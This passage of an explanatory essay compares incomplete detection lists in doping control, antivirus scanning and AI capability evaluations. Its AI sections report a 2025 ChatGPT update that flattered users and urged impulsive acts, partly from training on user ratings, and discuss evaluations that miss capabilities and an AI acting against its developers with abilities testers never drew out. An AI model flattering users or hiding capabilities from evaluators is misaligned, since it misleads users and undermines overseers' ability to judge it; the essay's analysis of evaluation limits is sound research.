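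An athlete who admits to doping risks a ban, so the survey made it impossible to tell whether any individual had admitted it. Each athlete thought of someone whose date of birth they knew, without revealing who it was. If the birthday fell between the 1st and the 10th of a month, the athlete answered a harmless question about whether that person was born in the first half of the year. Otherwise, the athlete answered whether they had knowingly broken doping rules by using a prohibited substance or method in the past 12 months. The tablet computer recorded the yes or no answer and the response time, but not which question was answered.

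Nobody reading a "yes" can know which question the athlete answered, but the researchers can still estimate the total. About 67.1% of birthdays fall on the 11th or later, so that share of athletes should get the doping question. Of the other 32.9%, about half should say yes because of the birthday. It follows that:

**estimated share who doped = (share answering yes − 0.329 × 0.5) ÷ 0.671**

For example, suppose 457 of 1,000 athletes answer yes. About 165 of these answers should come from the birthday question. That leaves about 292 from the 671 athletes who got the doping question, or about 44% of them. More than a third of the yes answers would have nothing to do with doping, which protects the athletes who admit to it.

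Ulrich and colleagues estimated that 43.6% of athletes at the World Championships (95% confidence interval 39.4% to 47.9%) and 57.1% at the Pan-Arab Games (52.4% to 61.8%) had doped in the past year. Doping tests found 2 positives among 440 athletes (0.5%) at the World Championships and 24 among 670 (3.6%) at the Pan-Arab Games.

Some of this gap is not evidence that the tests failed. An athlete who took a steroid in winter and stopped months before the championships would count as a doper in the survey, but could correctly test negative in August. The survey also did not ask which drugs athletes had used, as the 2026 review *Erythropoiesis-Targeted Doping in Sports* points out. The athletes whom testing missed might have taken unlisted drugs like THG, or listed drugs in amounts too small to detect. The survey is therefore evidence of how much doping the tests miss overall, but it cannot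 show how much they miss because they do not look for the drug used.

### Disputes over the survey

Ulrich and colleagues recognised that some athletes may have answered carelessly. The fastest respondents gave more yes answers, perhaps because they had already tapped "yes" twice to open the survey and kept tapping it. Leaving out the fastest 30% or more lowered the estimates to 30–31% for the World Championships and 45–49% for the Pan-Arab Games. The team treats about 30% and 45% as minimum figures, and also argues that dopers who lied or refused to take part would have made the estimates too low.

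A more serious challenge came from Andrea Petróczi, a co-author of the 2018 paper. *Hidden figures* (Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues, 2022) presented results from a second survey method that the group had used at the same two events. Each athlete saw five statements, four about birthdays and one admitting to doping, and reported only how many were true. The estimates were far lower and less precise, at 21.2% for the World Championships (confidence interval 9.7% to 32.7%) and 10.6% for the Pan-Arab Games (1.8% to 19.4%).

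The second method includes a check on whether people followed the instructions. One response button covered both "none" and "all five", and one athlete in 16 would be expected to press it by chance, whether or not they had doped. At the World Championships 154 of 1,203 did, about twice the expected number. Petróczi and colleagues estimated that nearly a third of athletes there had not followed the instructions. They think a similar share probably ignored the instructions in the first survey, which had no such check.

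They also question its assumption about birthdays. In countries where many births go unrecorded, official forms often list January 1 as the date of birth. An athlete who thought of someone with that recorded birthday would get the birthday question and answer yes. Suppose that 20% of the athletes had doped, and that 10% of the people athletes thought of had January 1 as their recorded birthday, beyond the normal number. The formula would then put doping at about 30%. The 10% is invented, and nobody knows the real figure, but the example shows that the bias could be large.

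Athletes could also avoid the doping question by thinking of someone else with an earlier birthday. They would then have a 50% chance of saying yes, whether or not they had doped. This lowers the estimate when the athlete has doped, since the honest answer would have been yes, and raises it when the athlete has not.

Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes*, replied that the second method had failed on an easier question. At the Pan-Arab Games, both surveys also asked about vitamin, mineral and herbal supplements, which athletes have little reason to hide. The first method estimated that about 70% of athletes used them, in line with earlier research. The second estimated 8.6%, which is hard to believe. Petróczi and colleagues themselves mention records from athletes selected for doping control, about 37% of whom reported taking supplements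 within the past few days.

The reply suggests that athletes lost count because they had to keep a running total in their heads. When Ulrich and colleagues reanalysed the second survey on this assumption, the doping estimates rose to at least 36.7% and 39.9%. This model fitted the World Championships data worse than Petróczi's model but fitted the Pan-Arab data better, so the fit alone does not settle the dispute.

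Blood samples may help show how common doping was at the World Championships in Daegu. Petróczi and colleagues cite a study that used markers from the athlete biological passport, a record of an athlete's blood values over time, to estimate that 18% of endurance athletes there had blood-doped. They see this as support for their own figure of 21.2%. But the study covered only blood doping among endurance athletes, so it does not rule out a higher overall rate.

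The supplement question is a strong reason to distrust the second method's low estimates, and the January 1 problem is a good reason not to take 43.6% or 57.1% at face value. The choice of estimate makes little difference to the main conclusion for the World Championships, where even the bottom of the lower confidence interval, 9.7%, is about twenty times the share of athletes who tested positive. The case is weaker for the Pan-Arab Games, where the lower interval starts at 1.8%, below the 3.6% who tested positive.

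All of these data are from 2011, and Ulrich and colleagues say that their reply does not address how common doping is today. According to *Health and Performance Challenges in the Era of Human Enhancement* (2025), the available data suggest that most athletes who compete under WADA's rules do not dope. The World Championships estimates above are compatible with this, since all of them are below 50%. But even if 20% or 30% of athletes doped, that would be many times the share of samples that test positive.

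### Why signatures miss new malware

An antivirus company can write a signature only after it has obtained a copy of the malware, much as UCLA could not develop a test for THG until it had the syringe. Until then, its scanner can recognise the new file only if the file shares code with older malware. Signatures are already very reliable for the files they describe, so better matching would do little to help detect malware the company has not yet obtained.

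Companies can shorten the delay by collecting suspicious files from their customers and quickly sending out new signatures. This takes much less time than the five months doping laboratories needed for THG. But by the time a company has a copy, the malware may already have infected someone's computer.

A program that could examine any file and work out whether it was a virus would not need a list at all. In the 1980s the American computer scientist Fred Cohen proved that no such program can always be right. Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, presents the theory together with experiments on real machines. A virus here means a program that infects other programs so that they spread it further. Cohen's proof assumes that a perfect detector exists and shows that this leads to a contradiction:

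1. Suppose that a program D can read any other program and always correctly answer whether it is a virus.
2. Someone can then write a new program, which *Cure of Computer Viruses* calls "contradictory-virus", that contains D and asks it about the new program itself.
3. If D answers "virus", the new program infects nothing. If D answers "not a virus", it infects other programs.
4. An answer of "virus" is therefore wrong, because the program does not spread. An answer of "not a virus" is also wrong, because it does.
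5. D must give a wrong answer about this program, so a detector that is always right cannot exist.

The argument resembles Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. The new program only has to do the opposite of what D predicts, so it need not be clever or well hidden. A detector that never gave an answer would not be a counterexample, because Cohen's argument concerns a detector that decides every case.

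The theorem shows that every detector misclassifies some program built around that particular detector. A different detector may classify the same program correctly, so the theorem does not produce one virus that every detector gets wrong. It also doesn't establish how often a detector will be wrong about the files on people's computers, because a scanner could be right about every program written so far and still be wrong about one that someone could write.

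A detector can even avoid one type of error completely, either by flagging every program so that it never misses a virus or by flagging none so that it never raises a false alarm. Neither would be much use, but many detectors between these extremes are useful. A scanner could also mark difficult files as "uncertain" and pass them to an analyst. The contradictory program would cause little trouble for a scanner that flags files when in doubt, because the program is harmless when flagged and few users would need it.

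Cohen's result therefore applies as much to detectors that analyse what a program would do as to signature scanners. It has no direct counterpart in doping control, because a steroid cannot run the laboratory's test on itself and change its effects according to the result. In practice, signature scanners fail for a simpler reason, because antivirus companies have not yet seen the file.

### Scanners tested without updates

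AV-Comparatives, an independent testing organisation, used to measure this problem directly. It stopped updating a set of antivirus products and tested them on malware that appeared afterwards. In the November 2010 test, it used only new malware that had become very common soon after the updates stopped (AV-Comparatives, 2012). This made the test realistic, since a scanner that fails on common malware leaves many people exposed.

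*AV-Comparatives November/2010 Proactive/Retrospective Tests Results* (2010), a user's summary on a Dell forum, reports that the best product detected only 62% of the new malware. The products dated from August, and the figure covers scans of files that were not running. The products also used general rules about what malware tends to look like, so exact matching alone would probably have detected less.

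Such rules can also flag harmless files. An earlier round, reported in Virus Bulletin's *Latest AV-Comparatives results released* (2009), tested 16 products last updated in early February 2009 on malware from the following weeks. Avira detected the most malware by a clear margin but lost marks for false alarms. The top awards went to Microsoft, Kaspersky and ESET, which had a better balance between detection and false alarms.

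The best results were much higher by 2014. In AV-Comparatives' *Retrospective / Proactive Test 2014*, Bitdefender blocked 1,180 of 1,200 new malware samples, or 98%, with three false alarms. False alarms ranged from one for ESET to 16 for AhnLab. The 98% cannot be compared directly with the 62% from 2010, because it includes malware that the product stopped by its behaviour after the file had started to run. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from better file scanning.

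AV-Comparatives' *Heuristic / Behavioural Tests* lists frozen tests from 2009 to 2015 and none since. The nearest recent equivalent is its *Malware Protection Test* (2026), which tested 20 consumer products against 10,000 malware samples in March 2026. Testers scanned the files first offline and then with an internet connection, which gave most products access to their makers' online databases. They then ran any malware the scans had missed.

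| What the product could use | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan without internet | 91.2% | 56.1% | 98.6% |
| Scan with internet | 96.8% | 88.2% | 99.1% |
| Scan with internet, then running the file | 99.79% | 99.09% | 99.98% |

The average product missed 880 of the 10,000 samples without an internet connection and 320 with one. When the testers ran the remaining files, it failed to stop only about 21. The testers had removed some older samples that every product detected, so the set was somewhat harder to detect than a random selection of malware. Eight of the 20 products use another brand's scanning engine, so the 20 results are not fully independent.

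False alarms ranged from 2 for Kaspersky to 54 for Panda. Panda also had the lowest detection rate in both scans, so a product that raises more false alarms does not necessarily catch more malware. The AV-Comparatives report does not give the number of clean files in the test, so readers cannot calculate a false positive rate from it.

These results are much better than the 62% from 2010, but the test was also easier, because companies had about a month or more to find each file and add it to their databases. AV-Comparatives stopped collecting samples at the beginning of February and installed the products' latest updates before testing them in March. The scanners would probably do worse against malware released on the day of the test. The scan without internet may be a particularly poor guide to how well they would detect such malware, because the local database also had that month of updates.

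## The case that AI evaluations miss dangers they do not name

Doping laboratories learned about THG from a used syringe, and antivirus companies learn about new malware from infected computers. AI developers have had few such discoveries so far, so critics of their evaluations argue mainly from developers' published policies and from what a test can prove in principle. Two events allow a rough check on the critics' case. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered users too much, and in 2026 AI models found new weaknesses in cryptography.

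### What developers promise to look for

Around the time of a 2024 summit in Seoul, a group of AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the 12 published by then in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study from SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk. They used 65 criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention, 10% on one it barely mentioned, and up to 100% for a firm and detailed commitment.

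Nine of the 12 companies monitored between two and four risk domains, usually chosen from the four listed in the EU code. One criterion was whether a company commits to open-ended red teaming, in which testers probe a model for dangers that nobody has named in advance. Nine companies scored 0% on it, and none scored more than 10%. Amazon and G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, mention that red teaming might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA writes that it may test for "emerging risks", but none of the three describes a process for finding them.

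Stelling and colleagues think this gap matters more for AI than for older industries. Airlines and nuclear operators learned much of what they know about safety from accidents. An accident with a very capable AI model could be too large or too permanent to learn from in the same way. New capabilities may also bring dangers unlike those on today's lists.

Companies also rarely explain why they leave risks out. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% for giving reasons. Cohere, a Canadian developer, says it excludes nuclear and radiological weapons and self-replicating models because research on these risks is too immature, but that could equally be a reason to examine them more closely.

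Meta and Cohere did better on watching for new risks after release, scoring 50% each, although Cohere's process is mostly about security flaws. Meta also scored 75% for having a way to add new domains to its risk assessments. However, its process starts only once a model can enable an entire threat scenario, so it may miss a danger that is still developing. Most of the other companies scored 10% or less on both criteria.

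### How much the scores show

The study scores written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it promises. OpenAI's framework scored no more than 10% for open-ended red teaming, yet the company wrote in May 2025 that its red teamers test frontier models partly to uncover new risks. Anthropic described open-ended red teaming in research it published in 2022, but the SaferAI team gave it no credit because they could not tell whether the company still did it. xAI, by contrast, released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the usual report on a model's testing, despite a commitment in its framework to share evaluation results.

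A score near zero therefore means that a company has not committed to searching for unnamed dangers, so outsiders have no promise to hold it to, though its staff may still be searching. A high score would not show that a company's process works, because the study checks only whether its framework describes one.

The grading also involves judgement, and SaferAI is not entirely independent. It helped to write G42's framework, and the criteria come from a paper whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also worked on the study. The criteria are demanding. The best company, Anthropic, scored only 34% overall, and the median was 18%. But the result on unknown risks is poor even compared with the other results. A company that copied the best practice on every criterion would score 54% overall, but it would find almost no open-ended red teaming to copy.

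The scores are best read as a record of 2025, because some frameworks have changed since. xAI and Google DeepMind revised theirs while the study was under way, but none of the changes that Stelling and colleagues list affected the score for finding unknown risks. Anthropic's score is for the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. The new version dropped Anthropic's promise to pause development unilaterally. Companies that signed the EU code also have a duty to look for risks beyond the four it names.

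OpenAI had promised more in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from 2023. There it set up a "dedicated workstream" for adding new categories of risk and acknowledged that its list was almost certainly incomplete. The version that SaferAI scored had no such commitment. So a developer can make this promise, as one of the largest did when its models were far less capable.

Lists also do not constrain developers that have not adopted one. Six companies that had promised a framework in connection with the Seoul summit, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not published one by the time of the study. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither promised nor published one.

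### What a failed attempt proves

A second criticism would apply even to a developer with an excellent list. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound. A completed task shows that the model can do it, but after a failure, testers have no principled way to tell whether they have seen the model's best performance.

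The main example is a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo tried to exploit a common type of software flaw and succeeded in 5% of cases. Another team then gave the same model better tools and a better working procedure. It succeeded in 71% of cases on the first attempt and in all of them when allowed several attempts, so the first result was far below what the model could do.

The problem here was weak elicitation, not an incomplete list. The testers had named the danger and built a test for it, but the test was not sensitive enough. Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, argue that lists can also fail because testers can look only for capabilities they have thought of, while attackers may think of others. A model also learns from a far wider range of material than any person does, so its abilities may not be the ones people expect. For instance,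 a model trained on genomes as well as text might spot a biological threat that no expert would have thought to test for.

Better elicitation can reveal more about the capabilities on an evaluation's list, but it does not add missing ones to the list, just as a more sensitive nitazene strip would still miss the orphines. Examples of weak elicitation are therefore not evidence that a list omits anything.

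Incomplete lists make early warning harder. Developers often test for precursors, easier skills that they expect a model to acquire before a dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a precursor and the dangerous skill might arrive together, or close enough that both appear between two rounds of testing. If nobody has named the dangerous skill, developers will not have chosen a precursor to test for. The only warning would come from another test whose scores happened to rise at the same time.

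The claim that evaluations set no upper bound is easy to overstate, because testers who want to rule out misuse only need to know what an attacker could get a model to do. If the testers are better than the attacker at drawing out a model's abilities, their failure to produce a dangerous result is good evidence that the attacker would fail too. Developers have an advantage because they can use elicitation methods that most attackers cannot. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle, but they doubt that current evaluations meet the standard, especially against governments, and they note that anyone who stole the model would have the same advantage. They are more pessimistic about an AI system that acts on its own against its developers' wishes, because it might use abilities that no human tester had drawn out.

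Their figures come from a 2024 model, and a more recent result suggests that simple encouragement may now matter less. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Mythos 5.1 tried to exploit 41 known browser flaws, with up to 16 points available for each. The model averaged 11.80 points in a single uninterrupted attempt and 12.61, about 7% more, when the testing software told it to keep going each time it stopped early. Barnett and Thiergart had suggested that later models might need less help from special tools.

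The limit on how much text a model can process during a test can still affect the result. Outside testers who tried an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, on simulated computer networks found that it was still improving when it reached that limit. Anthropic therefore describes their results as a lower bound in the model's April 2026 system card.

### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

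On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It praised users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

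OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through testing. The company ran automated tests of the model's personality and of skills such as mathematics and coding. It also ran safety tests, had expert staff talk to the model, and tried it on a small share of users. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the process.

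The automated results looked good, and users in the trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of these impressions. It released the update because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

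Users' response was a poor guide because people tend to like agreement. OpenAI thinks users' approval also helped cause the problem. The company had started to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened another training signal that had kept flattery in check. Each change in the update had looked beneficial when tested separately.

The episode only partly supports the critics. Sycophancy is a behaviour, and safety frameworks mostly address capabilities. Chatbots could already flatter people when asked, and the problem was that this one did so unasked. An evaluation that tests the most a model can do is not designed to find out what it does by default. The harm was also much less severe than the catastrophes the frameworks address. The lack of a test for flattery is therefore weak evidence that the frameworks omit a catastrophic capability.

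OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and the company's published rules for model behaviour discouraged it. But OpenAI had not yet included it in the launch tests, much as the forensic institute in Victoria was slow to add some known nitazenes to its screen. OpenAI then added the missing test, as a laboratory would.

The expert testers' impressions are the most useful evidence here. Because they were free to report anything, they noticed something wrong while every formal measure looked fine. But their impressions were vague, and OpenAI gave more weight to the favorable numbers. Open-ended testing would have prevented the release only if OpenAI had been willing to delay a product because a few people had doubts they could not quite explain. The company has since promised to block launches on such grounds even when the numbers look good.

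### New weaknesses in cryptography

Cryptanalysis is a better test of the critics' case because it is a capability and could do great harm. It is the search for weaknesses in the mathematics that keeps data secret or proves who sent it. On July 28, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found a better attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures that had survived two years of expert review. The model had also found a faster attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, one of the world's most widely used ciphers. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) says that each result cost roughly $100,000 and that neither affects any system in use. According to the company, language models could not break even the most basic ciphers a year earlier.

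On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) made a more serious announcement. Each said that, while testing unreleased models, it had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They do not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public, but they now plan to move their own systems to newer cryptographic standards by the middle of 2027, a change they had expected to be several years away.

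The developers' frameworks already covered cyberattacks in general. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (February 2026) reports that every member company's framework identifies advanced cyber threats as a key risk. But OpenAI's definition of its Critical cyber threshold does not mention cryptanalysis, and neither do the two tiers that Anthropic uses to grade cyber risk.

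Evaluators had tested some cryptographic skills before 2026. *Evaluating GPT-5.2 Thinking*, by the security company Irregular, describes expert-level hacking challenges that the company gave to an OpenAI model before its release, and uses a cryptographic one as its case study. But whoever writes such a challenge normally knows the solution, so solving it is different from finding a flaw that professional cryptographers have missed.

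The April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview is the most relevant document, because it covers the model that produced the July results. Anthropic's cyber tests for that model included:

- 35 puzzles from hacking contests, all of which it solved
- 1,507 tasks that involved reproducing known flaws in real software
- attempts to exploit flaws in the Firefox browser

Outside partners also tested the model's cyber skills however they chose. Hacking contests usually include some cryptography puzzles, so the tests may well have touched on cryptography. But the card's cyber section does not list a test of whether the model could find new mathematical weaknesses in a cipher. Anthropic had already found that the model could detect flaws in cryptographic software, but these were programmers' mistakes rather than faults in the underlying methods.

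Anthropic released CryptanalysisBench, a set of cryptanalysis tests built with academics in Zurich, Tel Aviv and Berlin, with its July announcement. The company's system card for Mythos 5.1, published about a month later, reports four tests of cyber capability. All four are about finding or exploiting flaws in software, and CryptanalysisBench is not among them.

On this evidence, the frameworks named the broad category, but these two system cards did not report a test of the capability that mattered. This supports the critics, but the published lists evidently leave out some of what Anthropic and OpenAI test. The companies say in their joint statement that they test their models' cryptographic capabilities before release, though they do not say when they began or how they do it. Their wider work with their models also revealed the capability that the published tests missed. They found the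 weaknesses themselves and reported them to the US government.

### A missing test might not have been enough

The work on AES also shows how an incomplete list and weak elicitation can combine. In its first runs, Claude would not seriously attempt the problem because it believed improvement was impossible. It reported that it had found nothing because such a heavily studied cipher offered nothing easy to find. An Anthropic researcher told it to look for genuinely new ideas and, over the following days, refused to let it switch to an easier target. The key idea came three days after the last of these messages.

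If the April evaluation had included a test on AES and the testers had stopped after the first runs, they would have recorded a negative result for a capability that the model very probably had. The test would have improved the list's coverage, but its sensitivity at that level of effort would have been close to zero. The model succeeded on AES only after encouragement, whereas encouragement improved its result on the browser test by just 7%. This may be because the browser test used flaws that were already known to exist, so the model had less reason to think the task was hopeless.

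Checking a positive result can be slow too. Claude took about a week to develop the AES attack, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident it was right. A drug laboratory can compare a suspicious sample with a reference standard, but there is no reference standard for a mathematical discovery. The HAWK attack was easier to check because the researchers could run it from start to finish.

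### Whether broad categories already cover new dangers

Developers can reply that their lists are much broader than a drug panel. A test for isotonitazene may miss the next nitazene, but "cyberattack" is broad enough to include methods nobody has invented yet. The wording of the thresholds supports this reply. OpenAI includes "novel strategies for cyberattacks" in its Critical threshold, and Anthropic's higher tier refers to developing new offensive capabilities. On this view, it matters little that most companies monitor only two to four domains, because a few broad categories can cover more dangerous cases than hundreds of narrow ones.

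The reply is right about what the companies have authority to act on. In the THG case, the general wording of the doping rules allowed the arbitrators to suspend John McEwen, but it did not help the laboratory detect the drug. A broad category in a safety framework allows a developer to respond to a new kind of cyberattack, but testers still have to think of a test that would reveal it. In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that their own system for testing dangerous capabilities has this limitation, since its coverage of different domains "depends entirely on the modules supplied".

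Broad wording also leaves room for argument about which capabilities count. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that it had "yet to see novel offensive capability" in its models, about a month after announcing that one of them had devised new attacks on HAWK and on weakened AES. The two statements are compatible if a capability counts as offensive only when it works against real targets. Anthropic's higher tier also requires a model to carry out whole operations on its own, and OpenAI's Critical threshold requires working exploits or complete attacks. Under a literal reading, a model that could only find flaws in widely used ciphers might meet neither definition, even though criminals or a hostile government could use those flaws to do enormous damage.

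The best evidence for the developers' side is Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview in April. The model did so well on the listed software tests that the company gave access only to selected partners. That decision also kept the model's cryptanalysis ability away from most potential attackers, months before Anthropic announced it. The listed tests gave useful protection against a danger they did not measure, because the model was good at both kinds of work.

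This protection depends on the two skills improving together, as they apparently did here. It would not have helped with the ChatGPT update, which passed its other tests and was not unusually capable. It also would not help with a model that was exceptional at one dangerous skill missing from the list but mediocre at everything on it. None of the models discussed here fits that description, but a developer that tested only for the listed dangers would be unlikely to notice one that did.

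## The case for keeping a fixed list

Hospitals, doping laboratories and antivirus companies all use lists that they know miss things. The best argument for using a list is that testers who know exactly what they are looking for can find out how well their test works, and other people can check the result.

### What testers gain from a named target

A laboratory that tests for a named drug can compare its results with a reference standard, such as the one UCLA made for THG.

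An AI evaluation has no such standard, but it can have a fixed point of comparison. OpenAI measures a model's help with biological and chemical weapons against the tools available in 2021, and its help with AI research against what the company's researchers could do in 2024. Fixing the year guards against overlooking gradual progress. If each new model gave novices 10% more help than the one before, no single release would look alarming, but after ten releases the help would be about 2.6 times as great. A developer that compared each model only with its predecessor could miss this increase.

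A reference standard also lets the laboratory prepare as many positive samples as it likes, so it can measure sensitivity precisely. The nitazene strips' eight detections in eight street samples were consistent with a sensitivity as low as 63%. A laboratory that added a drug to 100 clean samples and detected it in all of them could rule out, with the same confidence, a sensitivity below about 96%. It could also measure the false positive rate by testing samples without the drug. However, prepared samples are easier to test than real ones, and they would not reveal that a drug breaks down in the body before anyone takes blood.

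AI evaluators have far fewer known positives. For finding new weaknesses in ciphers, they now have one, Claude Mythos Preview. If that model failed a new cryptanalysis test, the testers would have good reason to suspect the test or their elicitation. But a test that detects one known positive out of one could, by the same calculation, have a sensitivity of only 2.5%.

A named target also helps when somebody disputes the result. In John McEwen's case, the arbitrators could rely on a named steroid and a confirmatory test for it. If the laboratory had reported only that his urine contained something unusual, the finding would have been harder to defend and harder for an innocent athlete to rebut.

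For AI, the nearest counterpart to a fixed list is a commitment specific enough for outsiders to check. OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt development of a model at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In September 2026 the company released GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI (2026) describes as its first model to reach that level in cybersecurity. Outsiders can therefore ask which safeguards OpenAI specified and when, a more precise question than they could ask about a general promise to be careful. But while an accredited doping laboratory does not work for the athlete, OpenAI's own leaders decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, with advice from an internal group and oversight from a board committee.

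Laboratories can compare results only if they agree on a list of drugs and a cutoff for each. If blood contains 0.3 nanograms of a nitazene per millilitre, a laboratory with a cutoff of 0.1 will report it as positive and one with a cutoff of 1 will not. In the United States, CFSRE and a committee of the Society of Forensic Toxicologists recommend which new drugs laboratories should test for. *Recommended Scope for NPS Testing in the United States* (Krotulski, Ellefsen and colleagues, 2026) also gives a suggested reporting limit for each drug, in one of three bands. Ten of the 13 opioids on the list are in the lowest band, below 1 nanogram per millilitre. Some of these limits are provisional, because the committee may have to estimate them from similar drugs.

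AI developers can compare models over time in much the same way. OpenAI assessed GPT-5.6 Sol against its cybersecurity thresholds and placed it at High, one level below Astra. Comparing models from different developers is harder. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies may run and score the same benchmark differently, and that a benchmark stops being useful once the best models all get nearly everything right. It recommends prompting every model the same way, repeating the test, and checking that the questions were not in the training data.

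When a developer replaces a test, it can continue the series of results by running an older model on the new version. OpenAI did this in September 2026. It updated some of its alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as intended, and added Astra's results on the new versions to Astra's system card.

### A few items can cause most of the harm

A short list can also be enough if harm is concentrated. According to UNODC's *The threat of nitazenes and orphines*, part of the UN's 2026 reporting on drugs, fentanyls still account for the largest share of harm from new synthetic opioids, particularly in North America, even though newer families have spread. In 2024, 29 countries told UNODC they had found nitazenes on their markets, while 18 reported fentanyl analogues. A North American laboratory that dropped fentanyls to make room for newer drugs would probably detect fewer dangerous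 cases.

A short list covers more of the harm when a few drugs cause a large share of it. The UN counted 755 new psychoactive substances on the market in 2024, and the latest American list has 78 entries. If all 755 drugs did equal harm, a list of 78 would cover about 10% of it. Suppose instead that the second most harmful drug does half as much harm as the first, the third a third as much, and so on. A list of the 78 most harmful drugs would then cover about 69% of the harm, and doubling it to 156 would raise this only to 78%. The pattern is invented, but it shows why a laboratory may gain more from testing well for common drugs than from adding rare ones.

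The largest share can still be less than half, though, and the leading drug varies with place and time, as the British and Norwegian nitazene deaths show. If the leading drug changes faster than the laboratory updates its list, concentration is little help.

OpenAI makes a similar argument about AI, stating in its framework that a "limited number" of capabilities could pose new risks of severe harm. This is a judgement, because most of the harms on OpenAI's list have never happened, whereas toxicologists can count deaths by drug. Other developers track much the same dangers, but their agreement is weak evidence because they read each other's work. OpenAI, for example, acknowledges that its criteria for choosing dangers drew partly on Meta's framework.

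A few tests might also be enough because, according to the Frontier Model Forum, general skills such as mathematical reasoning and scientific understanding tend to improve together with more specialised ones. A model's general scores can therefore help developers judge its abilities in dangerous fields without testing every field. But the Forum warns that a model may improve in a narrow, dangerous field while its general scores stay about the same.

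Omitting an item may also do more harm in AI testing than in drug screening. A panel that leaves out a rare drug misses few deaths. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so a single missing capability could matter more than everything on the list.

### How the American drug list has changed

The American recommendations show how a list can be kept up to date. They sort drugs into three tiers: "strongly recommend", "recommend" and "consider". *Recommended Scope for NPS Testing in the United States* (Krotulski, Ellefsen and colleagues, 2025) listed 73 entries for the first quarter of 2025, and the edition for the second quarter of 2026 lists 78. The following counts compare the two editions, with one renamed cannabinoid treated as the same drug.

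| Drug class | Early 2025 | Stayed | Left | Arrived | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benzodiazepines | 13 | 10 | 3 | 3 | 13 |
| Opioids | 13 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 13 |
| Stimulants and hallucinogens | 13 | 11 | 2 | 2 | 13 |
| Synthetic cannabinoids | 13 | 9 | 4 | 4 | 13 |
| Semi-synthetic cannabinoids | 12 | 11 | 1 | 2 | 13 |
| Miscellaneous | 9 | 8 | 1 | 5 | 13 |
| **Total** | **73** | **57** | **16** | **21** | **78** |

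A laboratory that adopted the whole list in early 2025 and then stopped updating would have had 57 of the 78 entries, or 73%, about 15 months later. It would have done better on the drugs that mattered most, with 26 of the 30 entries in the top tier. These are shares of entries, not cases, so they are only a rough guide to coverage.

The opioid entries changed the most. Five orphines replaced five nitazenes, while the three fentanyl entries stayed. The dropped drugs may still be in use. The 2026 edition has exactly 13 entries in each class, so a drug may have been removed only to make room for a new one. One of the dropped nitazenes was *N*-desethyl isotonitazene, the most common nitazene in British deaths in 2023, and a British laboratory would have been unwise to drop it just because the Americans had. The committee tells laboratories to adjust the list to local trends.

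Cychlorphine is the best example for defenders of lists. The committee had it in the lowest tier in early 2025, months before CFSRE received most of the samples from the 25 fatal overdoses in which it found the drug. A laboratory that followed all three tiers would have been ready. The committee had moved cychlorphine to the top tier by mid-2026. But a recommendation helps only if laboratories act on it, and many states still could not test for the drug in 2026.

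The recommendations also name metabolites to look for, some of them predicted from similar drugs. One of these metabolites can come from either of two related nitazenes, so adding it to a test can help detect both.

### How long a new drug waits for a test

Suppose that new drugs appear evenly through the year. A drug that appears just after a revision waits almost the whole interval for the next one, and a drug that appears just before a revision hardly waits at all. The average wait is half the interval, which is six months for a yearly list and about six weeks for a quarterly one. Then the laboratory has to build the test:

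**average delay = half the interval between revisions + time to build the test**

In the THG case, laboratories waited nearly five months for a method, which gives a rough idea of the second part. The table below gives the average delay and how long a laboratory would have a working test while the drug was still common. Both figures are based on a five-month wait for every drug and on the assumption that a drug becomes common as soon as it appears.

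| Revision | Average delay | Time with a test if the drug is common for 1 year | Time with a test if the drug is common for 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 11 months | 2 months | 13 months |
| Quarterly | 6.5 months | 5.5 months | 17.5 months |

If a drug is common for only a year, as the leading British nitazenes were, revising the list quarterly more than doubles the time that laboratories have a working test for it. Even daily revision would save at most another six weeks, because building the test would still take five months. A laboratory that already revises its list quarterly would gain more by building tests faster, or by starting before a drug becomes common, as the lowest tier of the American list encourages it to do.

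Real delays may be longer, since somebody has to notice the drug first and laboratories may be slow to adopt a recommendation. The early 2025 edition relied on information from the last quarter of 2024 and the first weeks of 2025.

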